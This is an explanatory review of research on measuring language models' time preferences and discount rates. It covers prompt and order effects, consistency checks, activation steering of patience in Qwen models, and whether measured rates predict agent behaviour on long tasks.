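A model's discount rate can also change because of instructions in the prompt. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models eight choices between money in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment started at 20 cents and fell by one cent with each question, to 13 cents. Each model had to give the number of the first question on which it would wait for the later payment.

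Mazyaki and colleagues told the models to be "future-oriented" in one condition and "present-oriented" in another, then subtracted the average discount factor in the second condition from that in the first. A model that switched to the later payment at question 2 preferred 20 cents in four weeks to 19 cents in one week, which implies a discount factor of at least 0.95 for the three weeks between payments. Later switches imply lower factors. The largest possible difference between the conditions was 0.33, from 0.62 to 0.95.

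Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that maximum. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. They may have understood the instruction but answered in the wrong direction, because a more patient model has to give a lower number on this task and a model could easily associate the future with a higher one. Listing the questions in reverse order would test this explanation.

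A model could follow both of these instructions perfectly and still give the same answer to every neutral wording, so a large response to them isn't evidence of instability. The neutral answers are more worrying. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B gave scattered answers to the same question. When the researchers repeated the question in chats with DeepSeek and Qwen, DeepSeek's switching point moved from question 7 to question 5, and Qwen's from 5 to 4. DeepSeek's change amounts to about 0.10 in the discount factor, almost a third of the largest possible effect of the instructions.

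Grok-3 and Gemma had the opposite problem. They gave the same answers in every trial, even when the instructions changed. The task would also miss many real differences between models, because even a discount factor of 0.95 over three weeks is a discount rate of 89 percent a year. Models with annual rates between 4 and 11 percent, as in EconEvals, should therefore all switch at question 2.

### Does one discount curve fit?

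A curve-fitting program will produce a discount rate from almost any set of answers. To check whether the rate reflects a stable preference, a researcher can ask about the same preference in different ways and see whether the answers are consistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, did this for purchases. They gave six models a description of a user's tastes and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms in two ways. In some questions, they asked for the most the user would pay for an item. In others, they gave two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

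If a user would pay up to $400 for one flight and $350 for another, and both cost $300, the second would have to be $50 cheaper to be equally attractive. Ford and colleagues tested whether any set of item values could explain a model's average answers to questions about both maximum prices and required discounts. They ran each question 15 times, and the test allowed for random variation between runs. Across nine combinations of product and user, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B failed all nine tests, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed four.

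Even the best-fitting values missed the average answers by 2 to 6 percent of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 percent for hotels. In 2 to 13 percent of comparisons, depending on the model, one kind of question clearly favoured one item and the other kind favoured its rival.

Ford and colleagues didn't test choices over time, and sums of money may be easier to value consistently than hotel rooms. But even a small inconsistency would distort an estimated discount rate, especially when the delay is short. If the wording changed a model's valuation of a later payment by 5 percent, its estimated yearly rate would change by about 1 percentage point for a five-year delay, 5 points for a one-year delay and 59 points for a one-month delay.

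The same approach would work for time preference. If a model says that $125 in a year is as good as $100 now, it should answer $100 when asked what amount now is as good as $125 in a year. Another test breaks a long delay into steps. The researcher asks what amount in 8 months would match $100 now, what amount in 16 months would match that 8-month amount, and what amount in 24 months would match the 16-month amount. The final amount should equal the model's answer when asked directly what amount in 24 months would match $100 now, whichever discount curve it follows. If it doesn't, no single curve fits the model's answers, so choosing between an exponential and a hyperbolic one is pointless.

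Read found that people discount more when a delay is split up, so a model that failed this consistency test might just resemble people. Ford and colleagues say it is more useful to ask whether models are less consistent than the people they stand in for, but their study had no human participants.

### Controls

Inconsistent answers don't show what caused the inconsistency. Each of the following controls tests one possible cause.

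| Control | What it removes or exposes |
|---|---|
| Swap the order and labels of the options | A habit of picking the first option, or the one labelled A |
| Ask for the model's own choice, then for a user's | Guesses about what the user wants |
| Put both payments on the same date | Misread amounts and preferences unrelated to waiting |
| State a discount rate or a deadline | Inability to work out the answer |
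| Leave out words like "patient" and "busy" | Obedience to an instruction about patience |
| In bargaining, allow only numerical offers | The effects of persuasion and tone |

Order can greatly affect a model's choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked thirty models to choose between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 or more in ten years. This table shows how often four of them chose the later reward.

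| Model | Sooner reward listed first | Later reward listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly picked whichever option came second. Averaged over both orders, it chose the later reward 55 percent of the time, which makes it look nearly indifferent between sooner and later rewards. A researcher should therefore compare the two orders before combining them. Mazyaki and colleagues always listed the sooner payment first, so they couldn't detect this effect.

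Researchers can ask a model for its own choice and then for a user's, which is most informative when the prompt also describes the user. If adding that the user is saving for retirement changes only the answer for the user, the model is probably estimating that user's patience. If it changes both answers, the description is affecting the model's choices more generally.

When both payments fall on the same date, a model should take the larger one, and impatience can't explain any other choice. The equivalent test in a bargaining game is to remove the discount factor, as Liang and Xu did.

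The check with a stated rate, which most models in EconEvals passed easily, shows whether a model can do the arithmetic. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a deadline for a similar purpose. In some prompts, the money had to arrive within one, two or five years, so only the six-month payment would be in time. Claude Opus 4.7 always chose it, while a version of Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year payment about half the time. With a two-year deadline, the Qwen model changed its answer every time the order of the options changed.

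A model could pass the deadline test without understanding deadlines. The Claude models almost always chose the sooner payment when the deadline was under ten years and the later one when it was exactly ten. As Rios-Sialer and colleagues note, a cut-off at ten years would produce the same answers. Keeping the five-year deadline but moving the later payment to three years would help distinguish the two explanations. Both payments would then arrive in time, but a model using the cut-off would still choose the sooner one.

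Removing "patient" and "busy" from prompts matters because prompts with those words led to very different discount factors in Deng and colleagues' bargaining study. But no wording is completely neutral. In Nguyen and Ahmad's survey, a friendly or combative tone shifted Mistral-7B's answers by an amount comparable to the gap between real countries. Researchers therefore need several roughly neutral wordings.

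Restricting agents to numerical offers removes their arguments and tone, but it also changes the answer format. By Messing's rule, the design should therefore include the restriction as a separate condition, along with roles and reasoning.

### Could a changing preference still be lawful?

A preference can vary with context and still follow a rule. People discount small sums more steeply than large ones, yet we still say they have a time preference. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes earlier work in which models' values stayed coherent through translation into seven languages and changes to the option labels, but the paper itself examines how the setting in which a model is used can reshape its preferences. A model's discount rate might likewise stay the same when the prompt is reworded but change with the situation.

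Suppose a model advises one user to wait for $120 in a year instead of taking $100 now, then advises another user to take the $100. The second piece of advice is sensible if that user has credit card debt at 30 percent interest, because paying off $100 of it now saves her $130 next year. If the interest were 10 percent, the model should advise her to wait. A model that switched its advice at the break-even interest rate across many such cases would have a consistent preference, even though no single discount rate described all its choices.

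An agent's choices can be predictable without reflecting a time preference. For example, the order of the options predicts Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices quite well, but order has nothing to do with time. The case for a lawful time preference is strong only if the agent's discount rate responds to things that affect the value of waiting, such as debt, inflation or the risk of not being paid, and doesn't respond to the order or labels of the options. The rule describing how the rate changes should also predict choices in situations that the researcher didn't use to find it, and do so better than a model with a single discount rate and random error.

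Mazyaki and colleagues found that DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini became less patient when the prompt described a national disaster and more patient when it cast them as a finance minister. Both changes make sense, but they could also come from stereotypes about disasters and finance ministers. Varying the severity of the disaster or the chance of being paid would test whether the discount rate changes by an appropriate amount.

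A model may also have several preferences and switch between them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that inconsistent choices can come from several rankings within one model. For time preference, δ might be 0.95 in some runs and 0.70 in others, and the average of 0.825 would describe none of them. A researcher could check by estimating δ for each run and looking for two clusters. If the estimates were spread evenly, random error would be the simpler explanation.

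## Can a time preference be found and changed inside a model?

If all of a model's choices about time depend on one internal quantity, changing that quantity should change its discount rate in every task, however the question is worded. Researchers can try this on open-weight models, whose internal calculations they can inspect and alter. In two of Alibaba's Qwen models, they have found a pattern of internal activity that separates short-term from long-term answers. Strengthening it makes the models choose later rewards more often. But the pattern may represent something broader than time preference. In another study, changing models' attitude to risk also changed their discount rates.

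### Probes, patching and steering vectors

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Qwen3-4B has 36, numbered 0 to 35. Each layer outputs a list of 2,560 numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier words, and an MLP component, which transforms the numbers for each word separately.

A linear probe is a simple formula for reading information from a model's activations. Researchers record the activations for many texts labelled short-term or long-term, then fit a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is positive for long-term texts and negative for short-term ones. If the probe also sorts new texts correctly, the activations contain information about whether a text is short-term or long-term, but the model may not be using it.

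Activation patching tests whether the model uses an internal representation of time preference when it chooses. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that lead to different choices, copies one component's activations from the first run into the second, and measures how far the model's preference shifts. Suppose the model favours the later reward by 4 points on the first prompt and the sooner reward by 4 points on the second. If the copied activations cut the sooner reward's lead from 4 points to 2, they have recovered a quarter of the 8-point difference.

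A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's activations while it runs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains how to make one for short-sightedness. The researcher runs the model on the same question twice, once followed by the short-sighted answer and once by the far-sighted one, and subtracts one set of activations from the other. The vector is the average of these differences over many questions, which removes most of what is specific to any one question. Adding the vector pushes the model towards one kind of answer, subtracting it pushes towards the other, and multiplying it by a larger number makes the push stronger.

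### Where Qwen3-4B separates sooner from later

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used all three techniques on Qwen3-4B. They trained probes on 300 pairs of answers that contained no time words. In one pair, an organisation could focus on troubleshooting or on building its culture. The best probe, at layer 26, correctly classified all but one of about 120 answers it had not seen (99.2 percent). It also correctly classified more than 95 percent of answers in a second set that mentioned dates. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. But accuracy was already about 80 percent at layer 0, where the model has barely processed the text, so word choice alone must reveal a lot.

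For patching, the researchers used 71 pairs of prompts about investments. Attention at layer 24 had the largest effect: replacing its output with the output from the other prompt removed about 56 percent of the difference between the two. Attention at layer 21 and the MLPs at layers 35 and 31 came next. The researchers also estimated each component's effect from gradients, which show how much the answer would change if the activations changed slightly. This method approximates patching with less compute, and they applied it to both the investment prompts and choices between short-term and long-term answers.

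All four analyses pointed to layers 17 to 35, but those layers make up more than half of the model, so the agreement is weaker than it sounds. Patching and both gradient analyses also picked out attention at layer 24, which is more informative. However, attention at that layer also mattered when the model only had to say whether a goal, such as cooking dinner or becoming a top chef, was short-term or long-term. Rios-Sialer and colleagues accept that the two tasks may share a representation of time or only the process for producing a decision. Patching choices between two sums paid on the same date would help to distinguish these possibilities. If layer 24 mattered just as much there, its role would have little to do with time.

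Most of the patching evidence also comes from prompts that stated a deadline. Both prompts had one in 57 of the 71 pairs, and neither did in only 10. Those 10 pairs are the closest to an ordinary question about money now or later, and in them attention at layers 21 and 22 accounted for most of the effect, while the MLPs accounted for very little. The patching results are therefore better evidence of how the model handles a stated deadline than of how it weighs money against delay when no deadline is given.

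### Steering towards the long term

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then steered the model on 20 questions kept out of training. With the vector at a strength of 50 in layer 22, the odds of the long-term answer rose about 3.4 times, from roughly 1.2:1 to 4:1. If the model had to pick one of the two answers, the probability of the long-term one would rise from 54 to 80 percent. In open-ended replies, the model talked more about strategy when steered towards the long term and more about dealing with immediate problems when steered towards the short term.

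The model's writing got worse at a steering strength of 60, close to the strength that produced the largest reported effect. The researchers suggest that the model represents time along a curve, and that a strong push in a straight line leaves the curve.

The probe read the preference most accurately at layer 26, but steering was best at changing it at layers 19 to 22 and became much less effective from layer 23 onwards. In the patching experiments, copied activations began to affect the choice at around layer 19, and layers 21 to 24 contributed most. These results suggest that the answer is largely fixed by layer 26, which would explain why it is easy to read there but hard to change.

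An accurate probe can also produce a useless steering vector. At first, the researchers recorded activations at a line break after the text instead of at the end of the answer. The probe was still about 93 percent accurate, but they describe the resulting vector as "essentially normalized noise".

The 3.4-fold increase isn't a change in a discount rate, because the questions contained no sums of money. A typical question asked whether innovation should aim for products that ship this quarter or technologies that will matter in 20 years. A vector that made the model favour ambitious-sounding answers could have produced the same increase.

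### From business plans to money

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, came closer to testing whether one internal change affects different tasks. Justin Shenk also worked on the Qwen3-4B study, so the two studies aren't fully independent. Mráz and Shenk made a steering vector for the larger Qwen3-32B from short-term and long-term answers to 400 questions, mostly about topics like planning. They then asked the model to advise a user choosing between one sum now and another later. The delay ranged from an hour to ten years, and the later sum ranged from 1 to 100 times the immediate one.

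This table shows the results of steering at layer 40 of 64, averaged over all the delays.

| Steering | Later sum needed to match $100 now | How often the model chose the later sum |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term | $834 | 36.3% |
| None | $267 | 54.7% |
| Towards the long term | $112 | 80.4% |

The effect was largest at long delays. When steered towards the short term, the model always took the immediate money over a sum paid in ten years, even one 100 times as large. That implies a discount rate of at least 46 percent a year. When steered towards the long term, the same model would give up $100 now for less than $180 in ten years. That implies a rate of under 6 percent, so it looked about as patient as the models in EconEvals.

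A random vector of the same strength had a much smaller effect, and its direction varied from layer to layer, so it is unlikely that just any large disturbance would have produced the result. Mráz and Shenk nonetheless warn that their vector may represent a general style of short-term or long-term answer, because the long-term answers they trained it on were also more abstract and more concerned with prevention. The vector affected trip planning as well as choices about money. A moderate push towards the long term helped the model pass more common-sense checks, while the strongest push made its plans worse.

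They also didn't compare steering with simply telling the model to think long-term. If an instruction had the same effect, the vector might be working like a hidden prompt. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) made this comparison for other traits. In a lottery game, small changes in the prompt's wording changed risk-taking by large and unpredictable amounts, while steering changed it more smoothly. For altruism, strong prompts worked nearly as well as steering.

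Steering alone also can't show that the vector explains the model's usual choices. Alcohol can make people impatient, but that doesn't mean differences in patience between sober people come from alcohol. Researchers would also need to show that ordinary variation along the same direction predicts how patient the model is, for example which of two wordings of a question makes it more patient.

### Steering risk and moving the discount rate

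A model's discount rate can also change when researchers steer something other than time preference. Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs Mirrors Human Biases*, used a probe to find a direction that separates risk-averse from risk-seeking answers. Steering models along this direction changed their choices between lotteries, as expected, but also their choices between sooner and later rewards. Steering towards risk-seeking lowered their discount rates, and steering towards risk aversion raised them.

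In people, the correlation is usually the opposite, and those who are more risk-averse tend to be more patient. Leng (2026) suggested in a talk that risk and patience are connected differently in language models than in people. Steering along the same direction had only a weak effect on how models shared money, and that effect varied between models.

The published abstract, in the US National Science Foundation's repository, refers only to "several current LLMs" and doesn't report how far their discount rates moved. It therefore supports the direction of the effect, but not its size or whether it is common to most models.

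The result may have arisen without any change in time preference. If steering towards risk aversion changed a model's utility from linear to the square root of money, a researcher who still assumed linear utility would find that the model's discount rate had doubled, even though the model discounted utility as before. A more cautious model might also give more weight to the chance that the later payment never arrives. Both explanations predict the pattern Leng and Nguyen found.

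A discount rate calculated from choices between sums of money therefore doesn't isolate time preference. If one model's rate is twice another's, the cause could be a difference in their attitudes to risk. To separate the two, researchers could offer the model both gambles and delayed payments at each steering strength, then correct the discount rate for the curvature of utility. If the corrected rate stayed the same across steering strengths, steering would have changed only the model's attitude to risk. It would also be useful to test whether Mráz and Shenk's long-term vector changes choices between gambles, which they didn't check.

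Results for risk don't carry over reliably from one model family to another either. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) steered a Gemma model's choices between gambles using vectors made in three ways. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, however, steering towards risk aversion worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma models and better on Llama. Both detailed studies of time preference used Qwen3 models, so a similar experiment on Llama could turn out quite differently.

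### Does steering change bargaining?

The evidence suggests that some Qwen models have an internal direction that affects several kinds of choice between the short and the long term, but it doesn't show that they have a stable discount rate. Qwen3-4B's estimated rate was seven times as high when researchers searched for its switching amounts as when they used the questionnaire. They have found where the model processes these choices, but still don't know which rate is right. Both Qwen models are also much smaller than the leading commercial models, and they answered without reasoning first. Nearly all the evidence comes from choices between two options.

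No one appears to have published a test of whether steering a model's patience changes how it bargains. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) steered models in price negotiations, but didn't steer their patience. Such a test could resemble the one in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), which took a steering vector from the dictator game and applied it in other games. The vector increased offers in the ultimatum game, contributions to a public good and investments in a trust game. It barely changed the answers to three unrelated questions, so it wasn't just raising every number the model gave.

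A trait may not be equally easy to increase and decrease. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), adding an altruism vector made a model more generous, but subtracting too much of the vector also increased the model's offers in the dictator and ultimatum games. Researchers studying patience should therefore steer in both directions and at several strengths.

Researchers could first test steering in a game where refusing an offer brings a guaranteed payment in the next round. Suppose an unsteered model will accept no less than $40 now in place of a certain $50 next round, which implies a δ of 0.8 if it cares only about the money. If steering raises that minimum to $45, the implied δ is 0.9. In a game with no last round, against an opponent whose δ is 0.8, Rubinstein's formula then predicts that the model's share as first proposer will rise from 56 to 71 percent, if the opponent knows about the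 change. The model's offers in an ultimatum game should stay the same, because that game has no later round. If they changed, the steering vector would be affecting something besides patience, such as generosity or fear of refusal.

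## Do measured rates predict behaviour over long horizons?

A discount rate would be most useful if it predicted how an agent acts over a long task, for example whether it gives up an early gain for a larger one many steps later. None of the bargaining, choice or steering studies reports a correlation between a model's estimated discount rate and its behaviour on a long task. A few experiments come closer to testing this by asking models when they would stop waiting or by giving them a deadline. In these experiments, the wording of the task, the role in the prompt and the model's planning ability all had large effects, and no stable discount rate emerged.

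### What a test would need

To test whether measured discount rates predict behaviour over long horizons, a researcher would have to estimate each model's rate in one task and then observe the same models in a different, longer one. The longer task has to offer a choice between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later, because an agent that earns nothing by stopping early has no reason to stop, however impatient it is.

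A researcher testing whether measured patience predicts behaviour over long horizons would have to hold capability constant. More capable models finish longer tasks, and they may also answer questions about money differently. Suppose that across models, capability has a correlation of 0.5 with measured patience and 0.8 with success on a long task. Patience and success will then have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, even if patience has no effect on success. The researcher could avoid this by comparing equally capable models, or by changing one model's patience and checking whether its behaviour changes.

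The number of models she needs depends on the reliability of her measurements. Reliability is the share of the variation between models that comes from stable differences and not from measurement error. Random errors add to the variation in each measurement but not to what the two have in common, so they weaken the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

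Suppose the true correlation between δ and behaviour on the long task is 0.6. With the variances from the invented example that split δ into model, prompt and run, measuring δ by giving every model the same prompt once has a reliability of 0.62. If the measure of behaviour on the long task has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.33. A study of sixteen models, as many as in EconEvals, would then have only about a 25 percent chance of finding a statistically significant result. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 70 models. Using ten prompts for each model raises the reliability of the δ measurement to 0.94 and the observed correlation to 0.41, which reduces the number of models needed to about 45.

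### Holding out for a better job

Cook and colleagues estimated patience with a job-search game based on a 1970 economic model by John McCall. An unemployed worker receives a benefit and one job offer each day. If she accepts, she earns that wage every day from then on. If she refuses, she waits for the next day's offer. Each day she also has a stated chance of dying, which ends the game.

A patient worker holds out for a higher wage because she gives more weight to all the future days on which she would earn it. At the lowest wage she will accept, taking the job and waiting another day are equally attractive. Waiting costs her one day's difference between the wage and the benefit, but it may bring a better offer, which would pay her more on every later day. Setting the cost equal to the gain gives

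w − b = G × δ/(1 − δ)

where w is her lowest acceptable wage, b is the benefit and G is the average amount by which the next offer exceeds w, counting worse offers as zero. The fraction δ/(1 − δ) is today's value of a dollar a day starting tomorrow. Solving for δ gives (w − b)/(w − b + G). If she might die, this δ is her own discount factor multiplied by her chance of surviving the day.

Here is what different thresholds would imply if the benefit were $100 a day and offers were normally distributed with a mean of $200 and a standard deviation of $50.

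| Lowest wage accepted | Implied δ per day | Value today of $100 in a week |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | 0.20 | less than a cent |
| $150 | 0.48 | $0.59 |
| $200 | 0.83 | $28 |
| $250 | 0.97 | $83 |
| $300 | 0.998 | $99 |

Cook and colleagues gave eight open-weight models many versions of this game and looked for the wage at which each model switched from refusing to accepting. They counted a threshold only if it described the answers better than random choice, if the model accepted more often above it than below it, and if fewer than half the answers on either side were errors. Gemma 3, the largest of the eight at 27 billion parameters, almost always had a threshold. The smallest, Mistral v0.3, accepted nearly every offer. Two versions of Microsoft's Phi 4 with extra reasoning training did worse than the ordinary version.

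Some thresholds didn't yield a discount factor. Some models would accept a wage below the unemployment benefit, and no discount factor can explain that, because the worker would lose money every day. The researchers' regressions include 758 thresholds for Phi 4 Reasoning but only 324 discount factors. For Gemma 3, they include 1,080 thresholds and 874 discount factors.

The models' average discount factors mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8. Cook and colleagues note that this is out of line with estimates for people. For a given model and prompt, the estimates usually had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3. If the models' true averages were spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, a single estimate with a standard deviation of 0.25 would have a reliability of about 0.32.

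Averaging many estimates would reduce this noise, but it wouldn't remove the effect of the prompt. The researchers also described the problem as the sale of a financial asset that pays a dividend until the owner sells it. The table adds their regression estimates to give the discount factor for each description, with the other conditions at their reference levels.

| Model | Selling an asset | Looking for a job |
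|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Phi 4 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

Phi 4 looks much more patient than Mistral Small 3.1 when selling an asset and much less patient when looking for a job. These discount factors could therefore correlate positively with behaviour on a long task under one description and negatively under the other. Cook and colleagues suggest that the job-search wording may have triggered recall of McCall's theory, since many of the models identified the problem in early tests.

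The thresholds also did not fall significantly when the risk of dying was higher. They should have, because a higher risk makes waiting less valuable and so lowers the lowest wage worth accepting. Seven of the eight models showed no significant change, and OLMo 2's threshold rose. All eight models had higher thresholds when the average offer was higher, as they should, but so would a model that accepted anything above the average.

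Personas explained only 1 to 6 percent of the variation in each model's answers in this game. Steering with a vector for risk tolerance moved Phi 4's δ over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but had no effect on Gemma 3. A vector for patience worked neither clearly better nor clearly worse than the one for risk tolerance.

The worker's future has no fixed end, but the model only had to decide whether to accept one offer at a time, so its answers are evidence of how it values a long future rather than how it behaves over one.

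### Waiting for a second marshmallow

In the Stanford marshmallow experiments of around 1970, children could have a small treat immediately or a better one if they waited. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapted the test for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. At each step, the agent read in its prompt that another minute had passed and answered "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earned one point and ended the run, while waiting until the end of about 20 minutes earned two.

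*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) extends the same team's experiment to eight models. The two sets of results may not be independent, because the larger dataset may include the earlier runs. Both datasets list exactly 15 invalid runs.

| | Gemini only (19,200 runs) | Eight models (84,540 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ate at the first opportunity | 12.5% | 6.2% |
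| Ate at any point | 24.1% | 17.6% |
| Waited to the end | 75.9% | 82.4% |
| Average number of steps before eating or finishing | 14.8 | 16.5 |

(Bogdanov and colleagues also give a count of 14,025 agents that ate, which would be 16.6 percent. The higher figure may be an average over conditions.)

Overall, the share of agents still waiting fell sharply at the first step and then slowly, but the pattern varied by model. Few agents running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-4o-mini ate at any stage. Those running on Gemini and DeepSeek-3.1 mostly ate early. Among agents running on Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, one group ate early and another near the end.

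Of the agents that ate, ordinary discounting can explain only those that did so at the first opportunity. With 19 minutes to go, an agent should eat immediately if 2δ^19 is less than 1, which means a δ below 0.964 per minute. If it waits, the two points are closer a minute later, so it has even more reason to keep waiting. The same is true of hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting. An agent that knows how long the wait is should therefore eat at the first opportunity or never. Yet nearly half of the agents that ate in the first experiment, and about two thirds in the second, ate later than that. Random variation in their answers or something in the growing transcript could explain this.

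The test is also far too coarse to detect ordinary differences in patience. A δ of 0.964 per minute corresponds to a discount rate of about 1.9 million percent a year, so a model with any of the yearly rates from the choice studies, even GPT-4's 221 percent, should wait.

Personas had a much larger effect here than in the job-search game. The next table gives odds ratios, which are the odds of eating at a given step in the first condition divided by the odds in the second.

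| Comparison | Gemini only | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Child persona / adult persona | 66.3 | 8.65 |
| Senior persona / adult persona | 7.55 | 5.60 |
| Neutral about sweets / craves them | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| No attitude to sweets given / craves them | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Alone / sees other agents' choices | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Must question itself first / may do so | 1.42 | 1.10 |

When Manakina and colleagues removed both the age and the attitude to sweets from the personas, almost every agent waited. Most of the apparent impatience therefore came from the persona. A model that eats the marshmallow after reading that it is a child who craves sweets is portraying that child accurately. The personas in the job-search game may have had so little effect because they were mostly biographies, which specified a job and a home town but no urgent desire.

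Seeing other agents' choices made Gemini more likely to eat, but this effect disappeared in the experiment with eight models (p = 0.51). Seeing others' choices did change the reasons agents gave. Among agents that ate, 5 percent of those that could see others cited what the others were doing, while none of the isolated ones did. Reasons also changed over time, from desire early on to fatigue and calculation later. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models had probably learned how people talk about self-control, rather than becoming tired.

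### Choosing money that can't arrive in time

An agent can also look patient because it plans badly. In the deadline test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, many of the thirty models chose the larger payment in ten years even when it would arrive too late. This table shows how often four of them chose it, with and without a deadline.

| Model | All prompts | No deadline | Five-year deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
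| Qwen3-4B | 72% | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 59% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37% | 88% | 3% |

With no deadline, the rates at which Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.4 chose the long-term option differed by only 11 percentage points. Counting long-term choices over all prompts makes Qwen3-4B look almost twice as patient, but much of the rest of that gap comes from it choosing money that would arrive five years too late. Position alone doesn't explain its choices, since with a five-year deadline it gave the same answer in both orders 83 percent of the time.

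Across the one-, two- and five-year deadlines, Qwen3-4B chose the payment that could arrive before the deadline only 24 percent of the time. The strongest commercial models scored 95 to 100 percent, while most open-weight models about the size of Qwen3-4B or smaller scored below 50 percent. A study that correlated long-term choices with success on long tasks could find that "patient" models do worse, because weak planners often choose rewards they can't collect. Estimating discounting and short-sighted planning together, as Abels and colleagues do, addresses only part of this problem, because ignoring a deadline is a different mistake from looking only at the current round.

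### What is delay to an agent that doesn't track time?

In the marshmallow test, the prompt told the agent how much time had passed. Agents doing real work often have to judge this for themselves, and in 2026 coding agents were still bad at predicting how long their work would take. On ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from its compiled version and its documentation, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software predicted 72 minutes on average and took 17.5. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, predicted 99 minutes and took 85. Both agents tended to guess around an hour and a half whatever the task, and Claude's predictions were closer because its runs happened to last about that long.

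Agents did much better when asked afterwards how long they had taken. They were almost always right with access to a clock, and usually close with the time-stamped records of their work. When they had only a transcript of the session, removing every reference to time roughly doubled their errors. Much of their apparent sense of time seems to come from reading timestamps.

Errors in an agent's time estimates can greatly distort its measured discount rate when the delay is its own working time. They matter little when the prompt states the delay, for example that $100 will arrive in a year. Suppose an agent discounts at 1 percent a minute and expects a 20-minute job to take 80 minutes. It will value a $100 payment on completion at $45 instead of $82. An observer who timed the job would calculate a discount rate of 4 percent a minute, mistaking a bad forecast for impatience.

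An agent without a clock can still count the steps in its transcript, so it could discount each step. That discount factor couldn't be converted to a yearly rate, as with bargaining rounds of unknown length. A researcher could test whether time or steps affect the agent's choices by adding an hour's pause between steps and showing it a clock in only half of the runs. If the pause changes its choices only when it can see the clock, the agent is responding to time. If extra steps change its choices but the pause never does, a yearly discount rate doesn't describe the agent.

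### Patience and the ability to finish

Completing long tasks is not evidence of patience. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Despite its name, the time horizon measures ability, and a model with a long one could still prefer $100 now to $200 next week.

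Ability also affects what an agent should choose. Suppose an agent can take $50 now or work for ten more steps to earn $100. If it is certain to succeed and has a δ of 0.95 per step, the later payment is worth about $60 to it now, so it should continue. A second agent with only a 40 percent chance of success should stop, even if its δ is 1. An observer who assumed that success was certain would call the second agent less patient, although it is more patient and stopped because it judged its chances correctly. An overconfident agent would look patient because it overestimates its chances.

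Persistence also depends partly on the software that runs the model. GPT-5.6 took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex. Two agents could therefore differ in how long they keep working because of this software, even if they use the same model.

### A study that could settle the question

The long task should be easy, so that differences in ability matter as little as possible. For example, an agent could run a simulated workshop for three years, making routine decisions each month. In month 10 it can sell a machine for $10,000 or keep it and receive a larger guaranteed sum in month 22. It can't borrow or invest money in the meantime, and the machine produces nothing.

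The researcher could then use discount rates from a separate choice task to predict the exact sum at which each model would switch from selling the machine to keeping it. If the rates from EconEvals carried over, GPT-5, at 4.9 percent a year, would keep the machine for any later sum above about $10,500. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at 11.3 percent, would need about $11,200. If the later sum were $10,800, GPT-5 should keep the machine and Gemini 3 Pro Preview should sell it. The researcher would vary the later sum to find where each model actually switches, and use many wordings and both orders of the options in each task.

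The researcher would also need to check that every model understood the task. In some runs, the workshop would close in month 20, so the later payment couldn't arrive and every model should sell. In other runs, she would tell the agent which option to choose, to check that it could follow the plan for a year. She would then use models she had set aside to test whether the discount rate predicts the switching point better than a general capability score does. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so forty versions from three companies would provide less evidence than forty unrelated models.

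Changing patience within one model would be a stronger test, because the model's general capability should stay much the same. Mráz and Shenk's steering vector greatly reduced the later sum that Qwen3-32B required in ordinary money choices. A researcher could apply the same vector during the workshop task, at strengths that don't impair the model's planning. If the vector lowers the sum required for a one-year delay by the same percentage in both tasks, that would be good evidence that the money choices measure something that also guides behaviour over longer periods. If it lowers the sum only in the money choices, the rate measured from them is a poor guide to what the agent will do in month 10.
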